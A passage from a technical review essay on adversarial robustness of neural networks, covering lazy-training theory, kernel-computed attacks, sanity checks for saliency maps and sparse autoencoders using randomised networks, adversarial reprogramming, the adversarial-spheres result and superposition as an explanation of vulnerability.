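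They then fixed the perturbation length at 0.2 and varied how far each neuron's weights could move. On this easy task, robust accuracy against PGD rose from zero to 100% once the permitted distance passed about 25/√m. With 1,000 neurons, that distance is 0.79, which is less than 3% of the length of each initial weight vector (about 28).

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. But 25/√m has the same form as C/√m, so a network just past the threshold is still lazy by their definition, with a slightly larger C. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the score can grow by up to C, and a larger score takes a longer step to reverse. With C = 25 and d = 784, the score could reach about 25 while the initial gradient is only about 20 long, so the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary would exceed the length of the input. The guarantee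 is useful only if C is much smaller than √d, which is 28 here.

### The initial function can be made harmless

The proof by Wang and colleagues depends on the initial function f₀ having a large input gradient that lazy training cannot remove. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) start from a network that outputs zero for every input. They give each neuron an identical copy with the opposite sign, so the two cancel until training separates them. The initial input gradient is therefore also zero, and the proof no longer applies.

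Bombari and colleagues measure sensitivity by ‖x‖ · ‖∇ₓf(x)‖, which estimates how much the score would change if the input moved by its own length along the gradient. For a random linear function in d dimensions, this is about √d. They prove that the linearised network's sensitivity stays bounded as d grows if the activation is even (it gives the same output for t and −t) and the number of neurons grows somewhat faster than the number of training examples. The theorem applies only when there are at most about as many neurons as input dimensions, so it covers only small training sets.

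ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent are not even functions. In experiments on synthetic data, the sensitivity with the hyperbolic tangent levelled off at about ten times its value with t². A zero initial function is therefore not enough to make every lazy network robust.

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, found that in linearised networks with squared activations, a large initial function f₀ made the trained network more sensitive, while a small one had little effect.

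Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, multiply the network's output by a small factor ρ. This shrinks f₀, and training compensates by moving the weights further, up to a total distance of order 1/ρ. They prove that adversarial training of a network with one hidden ReLU layer can then come arbitrarily close to the lowest adversarial error any classifier could achieve, even though the weights stay near their initial values.

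Their proof assumes that the training program always finds the worst perturbation, which PGD may not do, and that training stops early. It also keeps d fixed as the number of examples n grows, and sets the width to √n and ρ to n^(−1/6). Wang and colleagues instead let d grow and keep the scale of the output fixed.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) takes Wang and colleagues' theorem as a sign that robustness may be incompatible with lazy training in general. Li and Telgarsky's result is evidence against such a general claim. Whether a lazy network inherits the fragility of its random initialization also depends on how large the initial function is and how far the weights are allowed to move.

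### An attack computed before training

Even without f₀, the correction that training adds can be fragile. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used the kernel formula to compute an attack on a network before training it. For an input x with label y, and with f₀ left out, the attack on the fully trained network is an FGSM step:

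x′ = x − y · ε · sign(∇ₓ [T(x, X) · T(X, X)⁻¹ · Y])

They then trained wide networks with one hidden layer and a small learning rate. Throughout training, the networks' loss gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the kernel's. The kernel's perturbations reduced accuracy about as much as perturbations computed on the networks themselves, and on CIFAR-10 cars and planes they eventually reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

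This attacker needs neither the trained weights nor a substitute network to practise on. The formula includes the training images X and their labels Y, so the attack doesn't show that the vulnerability was already present in the random weights. If someone relabelled the same photographs by whether the background is light or dark, the attack would change even though the initial network stayed the same.

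Random weights alone are therefore not enough to compute this attack, and in the infinitely wide limit they are not needed. The kernel in that limit depends on the architecture but not on the particular random draw, so two very wide lazy networks with the same architecture and training data share an attack direction, unlike two untrained networks.

Tsilivis and Kempe also used the eigenvectors of T(X, X) to split the kernel's prediction into features. The features with the largest eigenvalues, which training fits first, tended to be robust to perturbations. Many others predicted the class well but were easy to reverse with a perturbation, like the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. Keeping only the robust features did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust.

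### Practical networks leave the lazy regime

The attack formula uses the kernel at the initial weights, so it fails if training changes the kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe checked for such changes by training a deep convolutional network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and recomputing the kernel from the current weights during training. They measured how far the kernel had rotated, which doesn't depend on its overall size.

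The kernel rotated a great deal early in training and then slowed down. It rotated further under adversarial training than under ordinary training, but almost stopped after a few epochs. Under ordinary training it also kept growing, and ended up orders of magnitude larger than after adversarial training. The initial kernel therefore describes either trained network poorly.

A linear approximation may work again in the later, slower phase, but it would be centred on weights that training has already shaped. Something similar may happen in language models. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) hypothesises that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards is lazy around the pretrained weights. Theorems about random weights would not cover such a model, however little fine-tuning changed its weights, because the pretrained weights are not random.

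The weights of practical networks also move too far during training for the theorem to apply. If a neuron's weight vector moves by 3% of its length, the cosine of the angle between its initial and final positions is still above 0.999. Allen-Zhu and Li found a cosine of at most about 0.2 for most neurons in AlexNet and ResNet-34. Wang and colleagues point out that their theorem also covers scaled-up copies of lazy networks, since scaling all the weights doesn't change the sign of the score. But scaling doesn't change angles either, so this extension cannot include networks whose neurons have turned so far.

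Small demonstrations can leave the regime too, as BenShmuel's networks did on their first step of Adam.

Engineers have little reason to keep a network in the lazy regime during training. According to *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), lazy behaviour typically occurs in networks with large initial weights and many more parameters than they need, and researchers consider it undesirable in practice. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) cites theoretical evidence that networks can perform better in the rich regime.

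### Does the choice of initial weights still matter after training?

Even outside the lazy regime, the initial weights could affect robustness by influencing where training ends. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, derive a bound on how much a perturbation of length ε can change a network's output after t rounds of training:

change in output ≤ ε × the product over all layers of (2ᵗ‖W₀‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹‖W\*‖)

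For each layer, W₀ is the initial weight matrix and W\* is the one that training converges to. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The bound grows with larger initial weights and longer training, and Ennadir and colleagues infer that both make a network more vulnerable.

The inference is weak because an upper bound can grow while the true value stays the same. For a two-layer network in which all the norms are 1, the bound after ten rounds allows the output to change by 9.4 million times ε. But if training has reached W\*, the output can change by at most ε, since neither layer can stretch the perturbation and the proof assumes that the activations do not either.

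Ennadir and colleagues note that the bound grows much more slowly with t when the learning rate is small. They also show that the influence of the initial weights fades during training if the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped) in the weights, but neural network losses generally don't have this property.

Their experiments are better evidence. Most of them use graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another. On two citation datasets, Cora and CiteSeer, the number of links the attacker altered ranged from 10% to 40% of the total. Attacks succeeded more often when the initial weights had a larger variance, by 5 to 15 percentage points at some of the larger budgets. For an ordinary deep network on MNIST, several common ways of drawing the initial weights led to similar clean accuracy, but under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1, the best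 and worst differed by about 60 percentage points.

The choice of initial weights can therefore greatly affect robustness, but these experiments do not show why. Larger initial weights make the initial function larger and also tend to make training lazier, and either could reduce robustness.

A test on untrained networks could completely miss the effect of the initial weight scale. In a ReLU network without bias terms, scaling up all the weights leaves the distance to the boundary unchanged. After training, the initial scale can affect that distance, because the labels set the size of the final score and a large initial function is harder to correct.

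*Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) derived robustness bounds for several standard initialisation recipes. It predates the work that Ennadir and colleagues describe as the first theoretical study of how initialisation affects robustness. In the lazy regime, each extra layer multiplies the 2022 paper's bound by about 0.71 when the hidden weights have a variance of 1/m. Under another common recipe, with a variance of 2/m, depth makes the bound worse. These bounds concern the average effect of random perturbations, not the worst case.

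The effect of longer training also varies. In the citation experiments of Ennadir and colleagues, accuracy under attack rose, peaked and then fell while clean accuracy levelled off. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) instead reports accuracy under attack rising long after ordinary test accuracy has stopped improving, both in a fully connected network on MNIST and in two language models, a small GPT and the 160-million-parameter Pythia. Robustness can therefore rise or fall after a network has learned its task, and a bound that only grows with training time cannot predict which will happen.

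## When is an untrained network the right thing to test?

An untrained network is the right thing to test when a researcher wants to know what training added. It serves as a control, so the researcher measures the same effect in a trained network and in a network of the same design with random weights. An effect that is equally strong in both is not evidence of anything the trained network learned. If the effect is stronger in the trained network, the difference estimates what training contributed.

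If a trained and an untrained network give the same result, training may still have influenced the trained one, because different mechanisms can produce equal numbers. For example, they can produce the same distance to the decision boundary.

Untrained networks have been most useful as controls in interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs. Interpretability methods produce pictures or descriptions that look convincing, and there is rarely a correct answer to check them against. A random network has learned nothing, so a method that finds as much in it as in a trained network is not detecting what the trained network learned.

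### Saliency maps that ignore the weights

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's answer. The simplest kind is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, which attackers also use. Guided Backprop computes this gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. GradCAM builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from Guided Backprop.

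Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on a network's weights. They started with Inception v3, a deep convolutional network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the maps after each step. To compare maps, they used measures such as the rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

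The gradient and GradCAM maps changed as the weights became random, but the Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM maps hardly did, even when no trained weights were left. In a medical example, Guided Backprop gave virtually indistinguishable maps of an X-ray for a network trained to estimate children's bone age and for the same design with random weights, so a doctor could not use such a map to tell whether the network had learned anything.

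A very small network shows how this can happen. It slides one 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on the filter and on which of the nine neurons around that pixel are on. In a uniform patch, that pattern is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, so the map traces edges whatever the filter's weights are. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to an edge detector, an image-processing tool that needs no training.

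Some methods gave mixed results, including one that multiplies the gradient by the input, pixel by pixel. The background of an MNIST digit is all zeros, so the product there is zero whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape still appears in the map. The rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored signs and fell to about zero when they included them. Whether such a method passes therefore depends on how one compares the maps.

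Adebayo and colleagues used a second control, a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network was trained but learned nothing true about the classes, so it separates the effect of training itself from the effect of correct labels.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task can decide the outcome. Because an MNIST image contains only a digit, a good map should highlight the digit for a trained network and may also do so for a random one, in which case the two maps would be similar and both correct.

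Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the maps for trained and random networks should differ. In one, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the photograph that mattered when the network was trained, and both photographs when it was random. The plain gradient did the same. They conclude that the original test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other, and that it may be too easy to pass to be very useful.

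This refutes the claim that Guided Backprop maps never depend on what a network has learned. The maps are still unsafe for finding faults on ordinary tasks, where they looked the same for a working network and a useless one. Researchers still use the test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of a new image classifier and took the low similarity between the maps before and after as evidence that they reflect what the model detects.

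### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

The same kind of control has raised doubts about a popular tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a model's internal activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction, called a latent, stands for one concept. To check this at scale, they have a second language model describe what activates each latent, and measure how well the description predicts which tokens (words or pieces of words) activate it.

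Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the versions differed in both weights and embeddings. These are the results for the largest model:

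| Version | Weights | Embeddings | How well descriptions predict activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained | well above chance |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | random | trained | similar to trained |
| Fully re-randomised | random | random | similar to trained |
| Step 0 | as before training | as before training | similar to trained |
| Noise input | trained | new random numbers at every occurrence | near chance |

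Networks with random weights scored well if their embeddings were consistent, meaning that the same token always entered the model in the same form. Trained networks with inconsistent embeddings did not score well. A high score therefore requires consistent embeddings but not training.

The latents differed between the trained and re-randomised models. In one re-randomised model, a latent responded to the word "small", and its description mentioned adjectives of size. That response is easy to predict, but it only shows that the random layers preserved the word's identity. A latent in the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

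Heap and colleagues measured this difference by how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. So the autoencoders may well find learned concepts in trained models, but the usual score doesn't show it. The tie also didn't hold in every case, since the gap between trained and random was larger in the smallest models, and earlier work on single-layer transformers had found a clear difference.

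In a later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. They used trained language models, and either fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values or held them close to their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, against 0.72.

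Heap and colleagues' control shows that the score does not require a trained language model, and Korznikov and colleagues' control shows that it hardly requires a trained autoencoder. In artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, so an autoencoder can score well and still decompose the data incorrectly.

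### Measuring what training adds

Random networks vary from draw to draw, so a single one is a weak control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to emotions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The proposed test runs the same analysis on B random networks and computes

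p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 it is about 0.01.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares trained and randomised networks using probes, which are simple models used to predict a property from a network's activations. One probe classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a language model. It did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer were its results statistically distinguishable from those on 100 re-randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the trained model's middle layers beat the random copies. Probes can work on random networks because much of the information is already present in the words, and random layers pass it on.

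Another probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The random copies of this model kept its trained embeddings. The probe explained about 45% of the variation from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. It did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones. Because training also produced the embeddings, this control measures only what the trained layers add to them, not the total effect of training.

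A trained network can beat its controls by a wide margin. *PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) studied networks trained to solve equations from physics. It probed each network for individual terms of its own equation and compared it with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. In a preregistered test, a probe for the diffusion term of Burgers' equation, which describes a simple kind of flow, reached an R² of 0.99 (1 is a perfect prediction), against 0.15 for the controls. The networks trained on other equations rule out the possibility that any training at all would produce the same result.

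Patil and colleagues also explain why a more familiar control, shuffling the values of a physical quantity across space and time, would have been useless. Shuffling destroys the quantity's smoothness, and any network of this kind computes smooth functions, so even a random one would score better than the shuffled data. A control therefore has to keep every property that a network would have without learning.

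### Adversarial reprogramming: a control that looked too safe

Each of these controls assumes that the random network is a working network that only lacks training. Research on adversarial reprogramming shows what can happen when that assumption is false.

In adversarial reprogramming, an attacker makes a network do a different task by adding one fixed pattern, called a program, to every input. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, placed small MNIST digits in the middle of a large image and filled the rest with the program. They let the first ten ImageNet classes stand for the digits 0 to 9, in order. Without changing the network's weights, they then adjusted the program by gradient descent until the network classified the digits correctly.

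Reprogramming differs from flipping an output. It involves a task with correct labels, and the same program, which can be as large as the image allows, must work for every input. It also cannot succeed on a linear network, although a flip can. If the score is w·x, adding a program p gives w·x + w·p, and the second term is the same for every x. The program can therefore make one class more likely for every input, but it cannot change how the network responds to the digit. That would require the program and the input to interact.

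Networks trained on ImageNet reached 95% to 98% accuracy on the digits. With random weights, five of the six designs did far worse, and two were close to the 10% expected from guessing. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that a network's original task matters for reprogramming. The random networks got at least as many optimisation steps as the trained ones, so too little optimisation does not explain the failures. Two other groups also had much worse results with random networks, and one wrote that reprogramming them "usually fails".

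Elsayed and colleagues found this surprising because random networks compute rich functions. They suggested that the cause might simply be badly scaled weights. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, pointed to a related cause in a component called batch normalisation.

A batch-normalisation layer shifts and rescales values to give them a standard mean and spread. During training, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images and keeps running averages of both. After training, it uses the stored averages. In a new network, these are placeholders, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so normalising with them leaves the values unchanged. An untrained network that uses these placeholders therefore behaves as if it had no batch normalisation, even though it was designed to rely on it.

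Englert and Lazić ran one batch of 50 random-noise images through each random network and recorded the mean and variance of the input to every layer. They changed no weights and kept the recorded values fixed while they searched for a program. The last column of the table gives their accuracies, averaged over five random draws of the weights. The other columns come from Elsayed and colleagues, and a dash means the study did not test that design.

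| Design | Trained on ImageNet | Random weights | Random weights, statistics from 50 noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | – | – | 91.8% |
| ResNet-50 | – | – | 91.1% |
| ResNet-101 V2 | 96.6% | 17.6% | 90.9% |
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| ResNet-152 V2 | 95.3% | 10.3% | 72.0% |
| Inception V4 | 96.5% | 18.6% | – |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.4% | 11.4% | – |

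For ResNet-101 V2, the trained network's advantage shrank from 79 percentage points to less than 6. Most of the apparent effect of training came from how the experimenters had set up the untrained network.

Batch normalisation may not have been the whole cause. Englert and Lazić also changed how the program and the digit combine. They enlarged the digit to the full size of the image and blended it in at a weight of about 4.6%. They tried many weights and found that blending generally worked better than placing the digit in the centre. A run with the placeholder statistics would have isolated the effect of batch normalisation, but their main experiments don't include one. ResNet-50 V2 had already reached 93.3% in the earlier study, so a random network did not always need the correction.

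Still, subtracting the mean at each layer could plausibly help. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a very deep random ReLU network can give nearly the same output for every input. Subtracting the mean removes much of what the representations of different inputs have in common and leaves the differences, which a program needs. The deepest network Englert and Lazić tested, ResNet-152 V2, was at chance without this correction and was still the weakest with it.

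### When training makes reprogramming fail

Englert and Lazić also proved that random networks can be easier to reprogram than trained ones. Their theorems concern networks with one hidden ReLU layer and a new task with two classes. One class consists of noisy copies of a pattern φ and the other of noisy copies of −φ. The noise flips the sign of each entry with probability ½ − τ, so a small τ makes the task hard.

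In a random network, some neurons push the score in the right direction for this task and the others push it in the wrong direction. The program p leaves the helpful neurons alone and lowers the totals of the unhelpful ones:

- wⱼ·p = 0 for each helpful neuron
- wⱼ·p = −√(d/u) for each unhelpful neuron, where u is the number of unhelpful neurons

This gives one equation per neuron in d unknowns, so a solution exists as long as there are no more neurons than input dimensions. The expected accuracy approaches 100% as d grows, within limits on the noise and the size of the patterns. If there are far fewer neurons than dimensions, the program has length about √d, the same as an ordinary input in the theorems on flips. Those theorems also use the same random weights, but this perturbation is not small.

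Training can remove the variety that the program exploits. Englert and Lazić consider training data in which any two examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions (their inner product is positive), while examples of opposite classes do not. They prove that if training continues indefinitely in very small steps, every neuron either fades away in relative terms or lines up with one of two directions, v₊ for the positive class and v₋ for the negative. Apart from its overall scale, the score becomes

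f(x) = max(0, v₊·x) − max(0, v₋·x)

Whenever this is not zero, its sign is the sign of (v₊ − v₋)·x. A program only adds a constant to that expression, as in a linear network, and there are no longer any separate unhelpful neurons to suppress. If the new task runs against the learned direction, meaning that v₊ − v₋ points away from φ under the chosen assignment of labels, then no program can achieve more than

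accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · exp(−2dτ² cos²α)

where α is the angle between v₊ − v₋ and φ. For d = 3,072, τ = 0.1 and a cosine of −0.5, the limit is barely above 50%, which is guessing. But for an unrelated task the cosine would be only about 1/√d in size, and the limit is 99%, so the theorem rules out almost nothing. An attacker who can swap the two labels after seeing the task also escapes it.

The ImageNet networks show that ordinary training does not have this effect in practice, at least not on digits. Englert and Lazić leave it to future experiments whether very long training can cause it. The theorem does establish that a random network can be harder or easier to reprogram than a trained one, depending on the training data and on how the experimenter prepares the random network.

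### What a fair untrained control must match

The scale of the weights alone can make an untrained control look far more fragile or far more robust than it is. In a 50-layer ReLU network with no bias terms, making all the weights 10% larger multiplies the input gradient by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and making them 10% smaller divides it by about 190. Neither change affects how the network classifies any input or, as noted earlier, the distance to the decision boundary. But a researcher who judged sensitivity by the gradient would conclude that the first change made the network more fragile and the second made it more robust.

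A fair control therefore has to match the trained network in more than its architecture:

- **Weight scale.** Heap and colleagues drew the random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. The resulting models resembled the trained ones more closely than the models at step 0 did, especially in how strongly the latents responded. The original initial weights are the right choice for studying everything that training changed, including scale. Rescaled weights are better for asking what the arrangement of the trained weights adds.
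- **Normalisation.** Stored means and variances should come from inputs passed through the random network itself. Noise images were enough for Englert and Lazić, but images like those in the test are a closer match to what the trained network's layers have recorded.
- **Inputs and retained parts.** Both networks need the same inputs and the same preprocessing. If the control keeps any trained part, such as embeddings, the comparison says nothing about how much that part learned.
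- **Search effort.** An attack or a probe has to be fitted to each network separately, with comparable tuning. A perturbation computed on the trained network and tried on the random one tests transfer, which is a different question.
- **Number of draws.** One random network can be unusual, as ResNet-50 V2 may have been. A test at the 5% level needs at least 19 draws.

When an attack fails on the untrained control, we also need to check that it could have succeeded. If a random network assigns every input to the same class, no attack can change its output and no adversarial program can make it sort digits, for reasons unrelated to the absence of learned features. The simplest check is to run varied inputs through the network and see whether the predicted class changes. If the untrained ResNet-152 V2 had failed this check, the control would have needed repair before its 10.3% accuracy could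 support any conclusion about training.

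## Do small trained models predict large ones better?

A small trained model is better evidence about a large one than an untrained network is, because the small model has learned a task and can get it wrong. Some of its results carry over to large models better than others. In language models of very different sizes, attack success rises smoothly with the attacker's effort. Robustness varies with size much less consistently, and differences in training often matter more than size.

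### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues gave neural networks a task simple enough to analyse in full. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions at a distance of either 1 or 1.3 from the origin, and the network has to tell which. The two classes therefore form concentric spheres, and a correct classifier only needs to compute the input's distance from the origin.

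"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons to distinguish points on two concentric spheres. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The paper then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step. The point's correct label therefore stays the same, so changing a correct prediction produces an error. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

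A network can't push these errors much further away without making them far rarer. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top share μ of a bell curve begins. For an error rate of 1%, this number is 2.33.

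The proof does not depend on the network. For a given error rate, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is largest when the errors fill a cap, meaning all points above a certain height. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality. The height of a random point follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, so nearly the whole sphere lies close to its equator when d is large. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere starts just 2.33/√d above the equator, and any other arrangement of the same errors puts them closer to the average point.

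The formula gives these limits:

| Share of the inner sphere misclassified | Limit on the average distance, d = 500 | Limit on the average distance, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million only doubles the distance.

To see how close trained networks come to this limit, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 of them, using three designs, five training-set sizes and four random starts for each combination. The smallest design had about 500,000 parameters, and the largest had eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever errors were common enough to count, their average distance was close to the limit, whatever the design. On this task, a small trained network was a good guide to one nearly 60 times its size.

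Input dimension mattered more than network size. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors in the two-layer ReLU network. The average distance to an error settled at about 0.7 with 100 dimensions and at 0.18 with 500. Someone who ran the experiment only in 50 dimensions might have concluded that such networks are safe.

The smallest network squares the total at each neuron, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and we can check exactly whether it has errors. To have none, the boundary must pass between the two spheres along all 500 axes. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, even though its boundary was in the wrong place along most axes. A typical point extends a little way along every axis, so the faults average out. They no longer average out when an attacker moves the point towards the faulty axes.

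With unlimited fresh data, a network of the same design learned a perfect boundary. The theorem therefore only limits how far away errors can be if they exist, and doesn't make them inevitable. Ordinary training could also create errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect boundary and trained it on the million points, the average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors.

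### Natural images are not spheres

One objection is that the theorem depends on the shape of the data. A sphere looks the same in every direction, but handwritten digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others.

Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST. They looked for a region that contains about 1% of the digits but is as far as possible from the rest. The best one they found lay in the direction in which the digits vary most, at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. In principle, a classifier could make about as many mistakes but keep them five times further from the digits, so the error rate does not explain why the network was so easy to fool.

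Along a direction in which digits hardly vary, a region containing 0.01% of the digits was 0.084 away on average. So for digits, a lower error rate can come with a much shorter distance. Neither region is the error set of a real classifier, but they show that digits, unlike the sphere, have no close link between error rate and distance that holds for every model.

Experiments on adversarial training support the same conclusion. On the spheres, a network whose errors already lie near the limit can become more robust only by making fewer errors. Allen-Zhu and Li's adversarially trained image classifier, by contrast, became more robust while making more errors on clean images. The spheres therefore show that an extremely accurate classifier can have errors close to almost every input, but they don't explain why image classifiers do.

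### Superposition, from toy networks to image classifiers

Another explanation began with tiny trained networks, and researchers have since tested it on image classifiers. It assumes that a network represents each feature, meaning a property of its input such as the presence of fur, as a direction in the space of its hidden activations. If a layer has fewer dimensions than the network has features, the directions can't all be perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition.

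When feature directions overlap, activating one feature also slightly activates others. Most features are absent from most inputs, so this interference is usually small. But an attacker can slightly activate many features at once, so that their effects on one target add up. The dense mixtures in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory are vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. The rarer the features are in the training data, the more of them the network packs into those units. They trained 30 networks with different levels of rarity and attacked each with perturbations 10% as long as the average input. The task has no classes, so they chose perturbations to make the reconstruction worse.

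Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where networks stored features in opposite pairs. Reducing vulnerability through adversarial training also reduced superposition in networks that learned from equally rare features.

Nobody can yet set or directly measure the amount of superposition in an ordinary image classifier. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders to reconstruct the activations of ResNet-18 networks that others had adversarially trained at different strengths. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, and activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features interfere.

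In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled superposition in both toy networks and image classifiers. In their toy task, each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network has to pass this information through a bottleneck, a layer with few dimensions. The correct class can be recalculated after any perturbation, so flips and errors are easy to tell apart.

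With a two-dimensional bottleneck and a fixed attack budget, robust accuracy was 98.7% for two classes, 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. Robust accuracy did not depend only on the ratio of classes to dimensions. With four classes per dimension, networks with a five-dimensional bottleneck had a robust accuracy of 33.5%, three times that of the two-dimensional networks with the same ratio. Even among toy networks, extrapolating from the smaller ones would have underestimated the robustness of the larger ones.

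The toy network also makes it possible to calculate the best attack from the weights. To move the answer from class s to class t, the perturbation should point along

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_s and w_t are the weights that read the two classes from the bottleneck. The perturbations that PGD found were close to this direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

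Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10. They placed a bottleneck of 2 to 10 dimensions just before the ten class scores. From the last layer's weights alone, they predicted how an attack that turns a truck into a car, for example, would change the scores of the other eight classes. The attacks in this table had an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255:

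| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation between predicted and actual changes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The toy model predicted the form of the attack well. With a narrow bottleneck, the other classes' scores moved as the overlaps between their directions implied, and the pattern faded as the bottleneck widened. But it also implies that attacks should mostly fail once every class has its own dimension. Instead, the attack made about 80% of the correct answers wrong with two dimensions and about 85% with ten.

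Stevinson and colleagues argue that limited capacity does not explain the vulnerability, because accuracy under attack is low at every width. This is also evidence against superposition in the last layer as the main cause. Superposition may still matter in earlier layers, which the bottleneck does not control. They claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that every vulnerable network has it.

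Stevinson and colleagues' explanation of why attacks transfer between networks has a similar limit. In their toy task, 98% of attacks transferred when correlations in the data forced independently trained networks to arrange the classes in nearly the same way, but only 5% did when the data didn't constrain the arrangement. Vision transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 also arranged the classes similarly to one another, with cats near dogs. But when the researchers trained a transformer that had already learned from 14 million other images, the classes ended up evenly spaced, in an order that depended on the random start. If the toy explanation holds, attacks should transfer less well between these better classifiers.

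### Do larger image models resist better?

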